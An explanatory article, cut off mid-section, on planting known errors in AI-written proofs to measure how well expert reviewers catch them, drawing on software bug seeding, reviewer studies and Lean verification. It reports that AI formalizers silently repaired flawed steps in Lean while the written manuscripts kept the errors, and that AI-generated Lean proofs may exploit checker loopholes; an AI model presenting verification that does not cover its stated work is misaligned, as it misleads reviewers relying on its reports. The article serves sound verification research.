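# Planting known errors in AI-written proofs to test expert reviewers

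## What a planted-error audit is and where the idea comes from

A planted-error audit tests the people who check mathematical proofs. An auditor collects AI-written proofs that there is good reason to believe are correct, inserts a mistake into some of them, and sends the altered and unaltered proofs together to expert mathematicians for review. Because the auditor knows where each inserted mistake is, the share of these mistakes that the reviewers report measures how well they check.

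When a reviewer reports no error in a proof, the report doesn't show whether the proof is correct or the reviewer missed something. The test addresses this problem. Adding reviewers helps only partly, because they can all tire at the same tedious calculation. Mathematicians who build on the result may later find an error the reviewers missed, but that can take years and reveals only the errors they happen to run into.

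### One proof and one reviewer

Suppose one step in a ten-page proof correctly says that a function f is bounded because it is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included. The auditor removes the endpoint 0 from the interval and adjusts the surrounding text to match. The step looks almost the same but is now wrong, because a function such as 1/x is continuous on the new interval and grows without limit near 0. The auditor records the page, the line and the error, then sends the proof to a reviewer who has never seen the original.

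The original proof is the host proof, and the altered step is a planted error. The reviewer catches the error by objecting to that step for the right reason. If the reviewer reports no errors, the auditor knows that the reviewer missed one, which an ordinary review could not have shown. The reviewer may also object to another passage, which is usually a false alarm (the passage is correct), but occasionally the host proof turns out to contain a real mistake.

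A single catch or miss could be luck, so an audit needs many proofs and several reviewers. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a reviewer correctly identifies. It would mean little by itself, because a reviewer who rejected every proof would never pass a flawed one. The auditor therefore asks reviewers to say where each error is and what is wrong, and also sends them clean controls, which are host proofs with nothing changed, to measure how often they raise false alarms.

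A reviewer's detection rate affects how much a clean report can be trusted. Suppose 20 of 100 proofs contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches half of the errors and never raises a false alarm. That reviewer returns 90 clean reports, 10 of them mistaken. A second reviewer, who catches 90% of the errors and also raises no false alarms, returns 82 clean reports, 2 of them mistaken. The two reviewers' clean reports would read identically, but the second reviewer's are much more reliable. Reliability also depends on prevalence, the share of proofs that contain an error, which is 20% here. If only 2 of the 100 proofs contained an error, the first reviewer would return 99 clean reports, 1 of them mistaken.

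This arithmetic requires the rate at which reviewers find natural errors, the ones that an AI system makes by itself, but the audit measures the rate for planted ones. Planted errors might be easier or harder to find. Their representativeness is how closely they match natural errors in kind, place and difficulty of detection, and doubt about it affects every choice that an auditor makes.

### Proofs, gaps and referees

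A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved, and a lemma is a smaller one used to prove it. A proof is an argument in which each step follows from earlier steps or from facts that mathematicians already accept. In practice, authors don't write out every step. They say that a routine computation gives the result, or cite a theorem from another paper, and trust an expert reader to fill in the rest.

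This habit makes it necessary to distinguish gaps from errors. A gap is a step that may well be true but lacks sufficient justification, while an error is a step that is false or does not follow. The boundary is not sharp, because a gap that nobody manages to fill can invalidate a proof as surely as a false statement. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a reviewer then found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to repair, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts.

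Errors differ in severity, which is how much they damage the argument, and in subtlety, which is how hard they are to notice. The author can repair a mild error in a line, while the most severe ones invalidate the proof. An error can be fatal but nearly invisible, like a lost minus sign on page 30, or obvious but harmless, like a misprinted exponent.

Referees are supposed to notice errors in a proof. They are experts whom a journal asks to read a submitted paper and advise on whether it is correct, new and worth printing. They are usually unpaid and anonymous, and they largely decide for themselves how many lines to check. Their acceptance has never guaranteed that a proof is correct. Andrew Granville, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, told Live Science that some of the better-known and more scrutinized human proofs probably have problems too.

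Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, offers a different sort of check. A formal proof spells out every step so completely that a computer can verify it. A small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the basic axioms of logic and rejects the proof if one does not. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel checks only the formal text, so a person still has to judge whether that text states the intended theorem.

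### Radar screens and seeded bugs

The idea of planting errors is about half a century older than AI proofs of this kind. Gerald Weinberg proposed it for software in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971) under the name "bebugging". He borrowed it from SAGE, the Cold War network that the United States used to monitor its airspace. Operators of such systems watched a radar screen for eight hours at a stretch, waiting for rare events such as the appearance of an unidentified aircraft. Tests of their performance showed that they needed a certain number of artificial events to keep them in what Weinberg called a "satisfactory state of arousal". Because the system generated these events, it could also count how many each operator noticed.

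Weinberg wanted to plant errors in programs to counter programmers' overconfidence. Software would insert random errors into a program and keep a hidden record of them. It would then use the rate at which the programmer found them to estimate the rate at which he was finding the unknown ones. Programmers would know that their program contained errors they had not put there, which Weinberg expected to motivate them greatly. In an audit of proofs, reviewers' awareness, meaning what they know or suspect about planted errors, may change how they read.

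In the same passage, Weinberg conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a radar system can imitate an aircraft. Realistic errors are even harder to create in mathematics, because a plausible mistake in a research proof has to fit an argument that perhaps a few dozen people can follow, while a false radar blip only has to look like a blip.

Harlan Mills of IBM gave the method a statistical purpose in 1972. As the US National Bureau of Standards described it in a survey of software testing, testers insert known errors that resemble the real ones, run the tests, and use the share of seeded errors found to estimate how many original errors remain. The estimate assumes that the tests are as likely to find an original error as a seeded one. A planted-error audit is closer to Weinberg's scheme, which was more concerned with the programmer than the program, because it tests the reviewer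 and ideally uses a proof with no other errors. But anyone who uses the result to estimate how many natural errors reviewers miss must make Mills's assumption that natural and planted errors are equally likely to be found.

Software engineers soon looked for systematic ways to create the errors. One proposal in the Bureau's survey, by Tausworthe, was to alter randomly chosen lines of code. Another, the mutation analysis of DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, changes single statements to produce many "mutants" of a program, then checks whether a set of test data can distinguish them from the original. Its inventors assumed that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests which catch small changes will also catch deeper and subtler errors. The Bureau stressed that neither assumption could be proved, and that only experience with a wide variety of programs could support them.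 The same worry applies to proofs, since a reviewer who spots every reversed inequality may still miss a theorem applied where its conditions fail.

Seeding is easy to confuse with fault injection, and some writers class it as a type of fault injection. In the usual sense of that term, engineers disturb a system while it runs. They short a connection on a circuit board, corrupt a region of memory or drop messages from a network, and watch whether the system recovers. Nobody has to find the fault, since the engineers are studying its effects. A seeded error sits in a text, and the question is whether a reader or a test will notice it. A proof on paper does not run, so seeding is the part of this tradition that mathematics can use. (Planting a false step in a formal proof would be a poor test of readers, because the kernel would reject it before they began.)

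### Machine proofs and human readers in late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also offered Lean versions of "many of the proofs", but not all. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, looked through thirty of the number theory manuscripts, thought seven of them relevant and found one with a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

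Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised fourteen more. It said that it had found the problems in an internal audit, and a representative said that about half of the results had been published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish a low error rate, because they count only what one round of checking found. Without knowing how good that checking was, nobody can say how many flawed manuscripts it missed.

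At the other extreme, there are proofs that no person will ever read through. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, after running several independent checkers, the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their declaration of "full confidence".

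Most machine-made formal proofs are nowhere near that size. In *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026), which concerns small algebraic structures called semigroups, 445 semigroups each had their own generated Lean proof. The median proof had 334 lines, which a person can read, but the longest had 333,557, too many for anyone to read. Nine very long proofs contained close to half of all the text. The kernel checks the logic of all these proofs, so a test of human readers is less useful.

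A large part of the literature still depends on those readers. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of new mathematics preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before any journal has reviewed them) acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some companies pair readable text with a Lean version. The startup Axiom had such proofs accepted by peer-reviewed journals in the spring, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). When a proof has no Lean version, somebody has to check it by reading it. The blog Proofs and Prompts, introducing the series that includes Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026), said that AI has made papers easy to produce but that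 refereeing them still takes a lot of work.

Even the best-known measurements of what AI can prove depend on human readers. First Proof, a nonprofit project, gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. For its third batch, in October 2026, thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade anonymized answers to ten problems. First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, got nine right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that each answer had two or three referees, who scored correctness from -1 to 1. An average of 0.5 counted as correct, and the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this threshold allows for minor errors that are easy to fix. "Nine right" therefore means that a few careful experts,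 over two days, found nothing seriously wrong in nine answers. This is good evidence, but it would be better if anyone knew what share of serious errors such a panel catches.

AI proofs seem to be hard to check. Terence Tao, the Fields medalist, told Live Science that weak mathematicians used to be recognizable because they wrote badly and stressed the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal". After First Proof's first batch, early in 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described models that overstated a published result they cited, or made a crucial mistake deep in a calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, said they had learned from the round how difficult checking can be. Both spoke to Scientific American for *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

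The systems have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't necessarily make the referee's job easier. If serious errors become rare, the referee will be in a similar position to the radar operator, reading one sound proof after another while waiting for a flawed one.

### The steps of an audit

1. Choose the host proofs and establish as firmly as possible that they are correct.
2. Write the planted errors, grade their subtlety and severity, and record the place and nature of each.
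3. Compare them with natural errors and rewrite those that no AI system would plausibly make.
4. Settle the prevalence and what to tell the reviewers, then send out the altered proofs together with clean controls.
5. Score the reports for detection rate and false alarms.
6. Judge how far the detection rate for planted errors holds for natural ones.
7. Repeat the audit as AI models improve, reusing some proofs with known errors unchanged. These anchor items make it possible to compare one audit with the next.

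## How often experts have caught errors in earlier tests

Earlier tests of expert readers have had very different results. Mathematicians who read short proofs containing a clear mistake rejected every proof. Medical reviewers who read whole papers with deliberately inserted errors found about a third of the errors. An AI-written research proof is mathematics, like the short proofs, but it can be as long as a medical paper and is usually much denser, so neither figure directly predicts the detection rate an auditor should expect.

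### Short proofs with a clear mistake

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber describes how eight mathematicians thought aloud while judging whether short arguments in number theory were valid. All eight were active researchers who had refereed for journals, but none specialized in number theory. Weber told them that students had written the first four arguments, each of which tried to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. He presented four more as possible submissions to an expository journal. Three of those were sound, and Weber had made up the other himself, with a mistake in it. It is the closest thing to a planted error in these studies of mathematicians.

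The made-up argument is for a true theorem, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Multiplying them all together and adding 4 gives a new number, a, which also leaves remainder 1. The next step is the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1. None of the listed primes divides a, so this claim would give a contradiction. But 9 leaves remainder 1, and its only prime factor is 3. The claim can fail even for a, which would be 5 + 4 = 9 if 5 were the only prime on the list. Because the theorem is true, a reader can find the mistake only by questioning that claim.

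All eight mathematicians rejected it. They also rejected two of the student arguments, one of which assumes what it is supposed to prove.

Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012) used five of the same arguments and added one from calculus. The readers were 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University. They read on a screen that tracked their eye movements, with no time limit. The table shows how many readers in each group rejected each argument.

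| Argument | Weber: 8 mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock: 12 mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock: 18 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled cases and algebra (flawed) | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Assumes its conclusion (flawed) | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Primes with remainder 1 (flawed) | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Proof by contradiction (sound, but awkwardly written) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Leaves out a justification (disputed) | 5 | 7 | 14 |
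| Integral of 1/x (disputed) | not used | 6 | 7 |

Across both studies, 20 mathematicians made 60 judgments of the three clearly flawed arguments and rejected the argument every time. The students did so in 26 of 54 judgments, about as often as if they had guessed, so the mistakes were not obvious to everyone.

Still, 60 out of 60 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from only three arguments, the longest nine lines. The Loughborough readers also only had to choose "valid" or "invalid" without saying where the mistake was, which would not count as a detection in a planted-error audit. Some may have rejected a flawed argument for a bad reason, since the same 20 mathematicians rejected a valid argument, the proof by contradiction, six times.

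Weber's transcripts also show how often experts accept claims in a proof without checking them. He counted 225 times when a reader came to a claim that could reasonably be judged true or false. Readers accepted 122 of these claims immediately and without comment, accepted 77 after some thought, rejected 20, and couldn't decide about 6. In 15 of the 77 cases the reader worked out a proper argument for the claim, and in 33 an informal one. In another 19 the reader relied on examples, twice on just one. One mathematician accepted a claim about numbers of the form 3^n + 1, where n is even, after trying only n = 2, which gives 10.

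That claim happened to be true. Trying small numbers is a sensible habit, and it would also expose the false line in Weber's made-up argument, which fails for a number as small as 9. But it would not expose a false claim that holds for every number a person is likely to try. An auditor therefore learns little from the 60 rejections about how reviewers handle subtle errors.

Eye-tracking data showed that the mathematicians moved between lines about 50% more often than the students, 79 times per proof against 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighboring lines. The mathematicians were especially likely to go back and forth where a line needed a justification that the text left out. Inglis and Alcock took this as a sign that the mathematicians were working out the missing reason and testing it.

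The eye movements recorded at Loughborough also contradicted what mathematicians say about their own reading. Several of Weber's participants said that they first look over a proof for its general structure and then go through it line by line. On average, the Loughborough mathematicians were halfway through their reading time when they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. The proofs may have been too short to need scanning. Still, the mismatch is a good reason for an auditor not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how thoroughly they checked.

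### Misses and disagreements

For the disputed arguments in the table, an expert who accepted a proof that another rejected may have missed an error, or the two may disagree about whether a step counts as an error.

One of the student arguments goes from "3 divides n times n" to "3 divides n" without giving a reason. The step is correct, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. All eight of Weber's readers noticed that this theorem would fill the gap. Five rejected the argument anyway, two accepted it, and one said that it depended on what the student's course had covered. They lacked a rule about how much a student may take for granted. If an auditor had created this gap by deleting a sentence, and had counted every acceptance as a miss, the audit would have wrongly recorded that the two readers who accepted the argument had overlooked the gap.

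Inglis and Alcock suggested having a mathematician who accepted the argument discuss it with one who rejected it, to find out whether the first missed an error or the two have different standards. If the first missed an error, they should agree soon after the second points it out; otherwise they will go on disagreeing.

For *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one short argument from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure ones to accept it. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. Simple oversight can't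 easily explain that, though some may have been unwilling to reverse a judgment they had already given.

The Loughborough mathematicians split six to six over their own calculus argument, which derives the integral of 1/x, the logarithm of x, as a limiting case of the formula for other powers of x. One mathematician objected that she could not tell how the author was defining the logarithm and the exponential function, since one is usually defined from the other, but she added, "I bet it works." Another thought the argument was probably valid but left many assumptions unstated. Both were complaining about gaps, and neither had found a false statement.

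Disagreement may be less common for ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but regarded both as atypical. There was a strong consensus that the proofs using standard methods were valid. That consensus is hard to reconcile with the Loughborough result, in which five of 12 mathematicians rejected a conventional proof by contradiction. At least one of the five seems to have objected mainly to its presentation, complaining that the steps were in the wrong order and unexplained.

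An auditor can avoid most of this trouble by planting false statements instead of gaps. A false general statement has a counterexample, as 9 was for Weber's argument, and the auditor can show it to any reviewer who accepted the proof. If the reviewer then agrees that the step is wrong, they did miss an error. If the reviewer still disagrees, they are either being stubborn or have found a flaw in the auditor's work. AI proofs that rely heavily on computation will need extra care, since computation is one of the areas where Weber and Czocher found that mathematicians' standards differ.

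### Medical papers with errors inserted

Medical journals have run tests that look much more like a planted-error audit. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, put ten major errors into it and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. About 200 reviewers responded, and on average they identified roughly a third of the major errors. Two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

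In the same year, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues published a test in which they took a paper the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of these, 221 replied. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. A few commented on four or five, and many on none. Godlee and her colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether reviewers would do better if they had to sign their reports, or if they didn't know who had written the paper. Neither change made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found.

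The largest of these tests also came from the *BMJ*. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training improves reviewers' work. They took three published reports of randomized trials, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, just under half of those considered. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. They were unpaid and had three weeks for each review. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received materials to study at home, and a control group received nothing.

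Training helped a little. On the second paper, the two trained groups found about three of the nine major errors, while the control group found about two. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each group's initial performance. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training reviewers may slightly improve their detection of errors.

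Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, later analyzed the errors themselves. The reviewers as a whole found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. They most often noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection mentioned it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

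Individual reviewers varied a lot around these averages. Houghton (2022) gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the weaknesses of academic journals. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, and finding one had no effect on finding the others, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. The actual spread is wider, so some reviewers must have been more skilled or more diligent than others. An audit with only two or three reviewers could easily get a misleading detection rate because of who was chosen.

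Reviewers who went on to review at least one more paper also found more major errors in the first one (2.67 on average) than those who stopped after it (2.11). A similar difference is likely in an audit of mathematicians, since those who volunteer and finish the job are probably more careful than the average referee.

Reviewers do not always report every error they see. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the reviewers in the *BMJ*'s eight-error test recalled telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three of them, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments. That review would score three out of eight on a count of errors, although it gave the editors all they needed to reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues also recognized that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper. Few people point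 out misprints in a paper they think should not be published, which may partly explain why, according to Houghton, reviewers reported only about one of the five minor errors.

Stopping early does not affect reviewers' recommendations. Schroter and colleagues considered the papers poor enough to reject, and 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second one. About a quarter were therefore willing to see a paper with nine major errors published in some form, or at least did not advise against it. That is far less alarming than a detection rate of one third, but it is still a bad result, since these reviewers had nine chances to notice that something was seriously wrong and would have only one in a proof with a single planted error.

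There is also a little evidence about natural errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. These deficiencies are mostly missing information, so they are only loosely comparable to planted errors. The result still suggests that medical reviewers do poorly even when nobody has tampered with the papers.

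### What carries over to research proofs

Length is probably the biggest difference between the short proofs and the ones an auditor would use. The Loughborough mathematicians spent around 13 minutes looking at all six arguments, or roughly 20 seconds a line. At that speed, a 30-page proof with 40 lines to the page would take between six and seven hours, and a line of research mathematics usually takes much longer to check than a line about multiples of 3. A referee with one free afternoon has to choose which lines to skip and will miss any errors in them.

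Errors are also harder to see in a long proof, even for a reader who skips nothing. In the short arguments, both groups made nearly all their jumps between neighboring lines, because what they needed to check a step was usually right above it. In a research proof, a step can be wrong because it violates a condition stated 20 pages earlier. Inglis and Alcock cautioned that their conclusions held only for the kind of proofs undergraduates meet, and that mathematicians might read research papers quite differently.

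The effect of specialist knowledge is less clear. One of Weber's participants, an analyst, said that in his own field he could rely on intuition and a large stock of counterexamples, but that in number theory he had to check every step logically. Another said he would work carefully through a proof in his own field but would be inclined to believe one in an unfamiliar field, especially if it was in print. Both accounts are plausible, but both are self-reports of the kind that the eye tracker contradicted. A specialist might catch an error that only an insider would recognize, then miss a slip in a routine calculation because the argument feels right. The medical studies don't settle the matter, because Schroter and her colleagues deliberately chose papers on subjects that any medical reviewer should be able to judge. They do show that familiar material doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

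The effect of time is similarly uncertain. Weber's readers spent at most 20 minutes on any one argument, and he pointed out that checking a proof in practice can take weeks. More time should help, and research proofs clearly require it, but the *BMJ* reviewers had three weeks and still reported only a third of the major errors. A deadline is a poor measure of how long reviewers actually work. An audit should record each reviewer's hours, because an error missed after two hours calls for a different remedy from one missed after 20.

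Reviewers' judgments also depend on who they think wrote the proof. Four of Weber's eight mathematicians said that they would be quicker to assume that a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it than if a mathematician had. One of them explained, "There is something about trusting the source." *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* (Davies et al., 2021) explored the question by having mathematicians grade six undergraduate-level arguments. An AI system is neither a student nor a mathematician, so some reviewers may treat it like a weak student and others like a strong colleague, and the same reviewer may switch from one to the other as the systems improve.

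The perfect score on short proofs is therefore best treated as an upper limit, which reviewers might approach when the error is blatant and the passage is short. The medical figure of about a third shows that experts can miss a great deal in a long text, and the rate for proofs could be lower still. Medical reviewers know to look for methodological errors such as biased randomization, whereas a well-hidden false step in a new argument may not resemble any error that reviewers know to check for. Because the range is so wide, an auditor would do well to try a few planted errors on a few reviewers before deciding how large the full audit needs to be.

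### Mathematicians and AI-written proofs

None of the studies described so far directly tested how well experts catch errors in AI-written research proofs. The mathematicians read short arguments written by people, and the reviewers who were given full-length papers with planted errors were reading medical papers. Applying these studies' detection rates to AI-written research proofs is an extrapolation.

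First Proof, a project in which experts grade AI systems' answers to research problems, comes closer because its graders are research mathematicians reading AI-written proofs in earnest. For its second batch, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard University to grade answers from four AI systems. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, in the *Washington Post*, reports that seven of the ten problems got a passing grade. Any errors in the proofs had not been planted, and the grades measure the AI systems' performance, not how reliably the graders caught errors.

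Comparing the graders' reports on the same answer could reveal an error that one grader found and another missed, but not one that they all missed, which is most likely to happen with subtle errors.

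## Choosing the proofs and making sure they are correct

Errors that every expert misses can also distort the audit itself, because a host proof may contain one. Suppose an auditor plants a false inequality on page 12, unaware that the AI system made a fatal mistake on page 5. A careful reviewer finds the mistake on page 5, reports it, and stops reading because the proof has already failed. The auditor has no record of an error there, so they score the report as a false alarm and the planted error as a miss. In a clean control, the same mistake would make reviewers who overlooked it look more reliable than those who found it.

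No way of choosing hosts removes this risk completely, so whenever a reviewer objects to an unaltered passage, the auditor should recheck the original. Most of the checking still has to happen before the review, because having to recheck a whole batch of bad hosts would ruin the audit.

### Referees and reference solutions

The obvious way to check the candidate proofs is to have several expert referees read each one separately. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates contain a serious error and each referee catches half of such errors. One referee would let through 5 flawed proofs. Three would let through about 1 if they missed errors independently, but referees tend to miss the same errors, so the actual number would be higher.

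This method is also somewhat circular, since the auditor relies on expert readers to prepare a test of expert readers. The auditor can get around this by giving the people who check the hosts much better conditions than the reviewers will have. The checkers can divide a proof between them, write out every step that the text skips, and then compare notes. This takes a lot of work, but each host needs it only once.

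An AI-written proof is easier to check against a reference solution, meaning a proof of the same theorem that experts already accept. First Proof has one for each of its problems. If the AI system used the same approach as the reference, a referee can compare the two proofs step by step. Otherwise the reference shows only that the theorem is true, which isn't enough because a wrong proof can have a true conclusion, as Weber's made-up argument about primes did.

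### What a Lean certificate covers

A formal proof in Lean is the strongest evidence an auditor can get that a theorem is true, but it is much weaker evidence that the readable proof is correct, because the kernel checks only the Lean code. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), a model found the arguments for the ten results, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. If the model found a bad step while formalizing, it could have corrected it in the code and left the manuscript unchanged.

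This has happened with another proof, for Erdős Problem 650. The problem is to find how many of m whole numbers can always be matched to different multiples of themselves in an interval twice as long as the largest number. For m of at least 4, the answer is 2√m, rounded up. ChatGPT drafted a proof that assigned each number a pair of multiples, one from each half of the interval, and needed every number to get a different pair. Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, turned the draft into a complete Lean proof of 1,116 lines. Van Doorn, Li and Tang (*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, 2026) noticed only afterwards that in one case ChatGPT's rule could give two numbers the same pair. This confused them, because the formal proof was already finished. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle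 had replaced the rule with one that worked.

If an auditor had accepted ChatGPT's draft because it came with a Lean proof, the host would have had a natural error in its central step. The published paper has the repaired argument and would be a safe host, but it is no longer AI-written, because van Doorn and colleagues wrote the text themselves and cut the proofs to about half their length. When a candidate needs repair, the auditor should change as little of the text as possible, and reject the candidate if a small change won't fix it.

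Silent repairs seem to be common. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed single numbers, symbols or steps in short proofs and asked seven AI models to translate the results into Lean, which is almost a planted-error test of the translators. When the altered number or symbol was in the proof, the five models not built for translating proofs kept the alteration only 6.3% of the time on average, counting only outputs where it was possible to tell, and otherwise restored the original. The two specialized systems did better, at 41.8% and 26.1%. One of these, given a proof that rewrote 4 as 5², produced Lean code that rewrote it as 2².

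These were competition and undergraduate problems, most of the models were small, and the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages models to repair flawed proofs. Stronger models may follow instructions better, but they are also better at fixing proofs. An auditor can test whether the translator makes such repairs by giving it a copy of the host proof with a false step in it. If the resulting Lean proof compiles without any warning, the translator's success with the original is weak evidence that the written proof is correct, and somebody will have to compare the code with the manuscript line by line.

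The Lean code also needs checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit loopholes in the system. It recommends listing the axioms that a proof uses, because the list exposes any step skipped with the placeholder "sorry" and any extra assumption. For high-stakes cases it recommends Comparator, a tool that rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves a statement written beforehand. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a kernel bug, fixed in July, that would have let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even with Comparator. Using an up-to-date version of Lean and a second, independent checker are easy precautions.

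### The formal statement, the theorem and the announcement

An AI result usually exists in at least three versions, and they can differ. The formal statement is what Lean has checked, the published theorem is what the manuscript claims to prove, and the advertised result is what the company or the press announced.

OpenAI's list of ten results includes a theorem about "general two-player quantum games". In such a game, two players who share entangled particles but can't communicate each receive a question and return an answer. According to the theorem, if the players can't always win one game, their chance of winning all n copies played at once falls exponentially as n grows. The published version covers only games with one round and finitely many questions and answers, which is narrower than "general" might suggest to an outsider. The formal version also specifies that the entangled states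 are finite-dimensional. *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compared the wording with the Lean code and found no obvious weakening of the headline claim.

Other formal statements have been less accurate. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for instance, an interval that includes both endpoints) reaches a maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. Another puts the conditions in the wrong order and requires only that, for each point, the function be at least as large at some point, possibly the same one. That is trivially true, so Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader could mistake this for a proof of the real theorem.

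*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind and others maintain, gives an idea of how often formal statements fail to match the intended mathematics. Its contributors have corrected 291 such statements. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Four were impossible to prove as written, and seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier. Only three were weaker than intended, but these matter here because a valid proof of a weakened statement may not establish the published theorem. People who knew both Lean and the mathematics had already reviewed these statements, so an unchecked statement that an AI system wrote for its own proof is probably riskier.

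A formal statement that predates the proof is safer, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. When OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid, its Lean version used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes. For its benchmark of open Erdős problems, Epoch AI took most of the statements from the same collection and had the mathematician Thomas Bloom review the ones it formalized itself. It accepts only proofs that pass Comparator. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks that a Lean expert confirm any statement that is not already in Mathlib.

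Sometimes even the original question is unclear. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the website that lists Erdős's problems stated number 728 so vaguely that his intention was uncertain when AI systems solved it. The headline "AI solves Erdős problem" could be fair or unfair depending on the interpretation, but the proof is correct either way. An auditor should send reviewers the exact theorem without the announcement. Otherwise some of them will object that the result is oversold, which may be true but is not an error in the proof.

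### An objection caused by a missing overbar

A reviewer who reads a damaged copy of a correct host proof can still write a convincing report of an error. Sienicki and Sienicki did this with the quantum games manuscript and published a correction.

The proof of the lemma they questioned builds a list of games, starting from an empty one. At each step, it assumes the players win every game on the list. If their average chance of losing a remaining game is then above a threshold δ, at least one of those games has a loss probability above δ, and the proof adds that game to the list. Each addition multiplies the chance of winning the whole list by less than 1 − δ. That chance can't fall below the chance of winning all n games, so the process has to stop. When it does, players who win every listed game have an average chance of at least 1 − δ of winning the remaining games.

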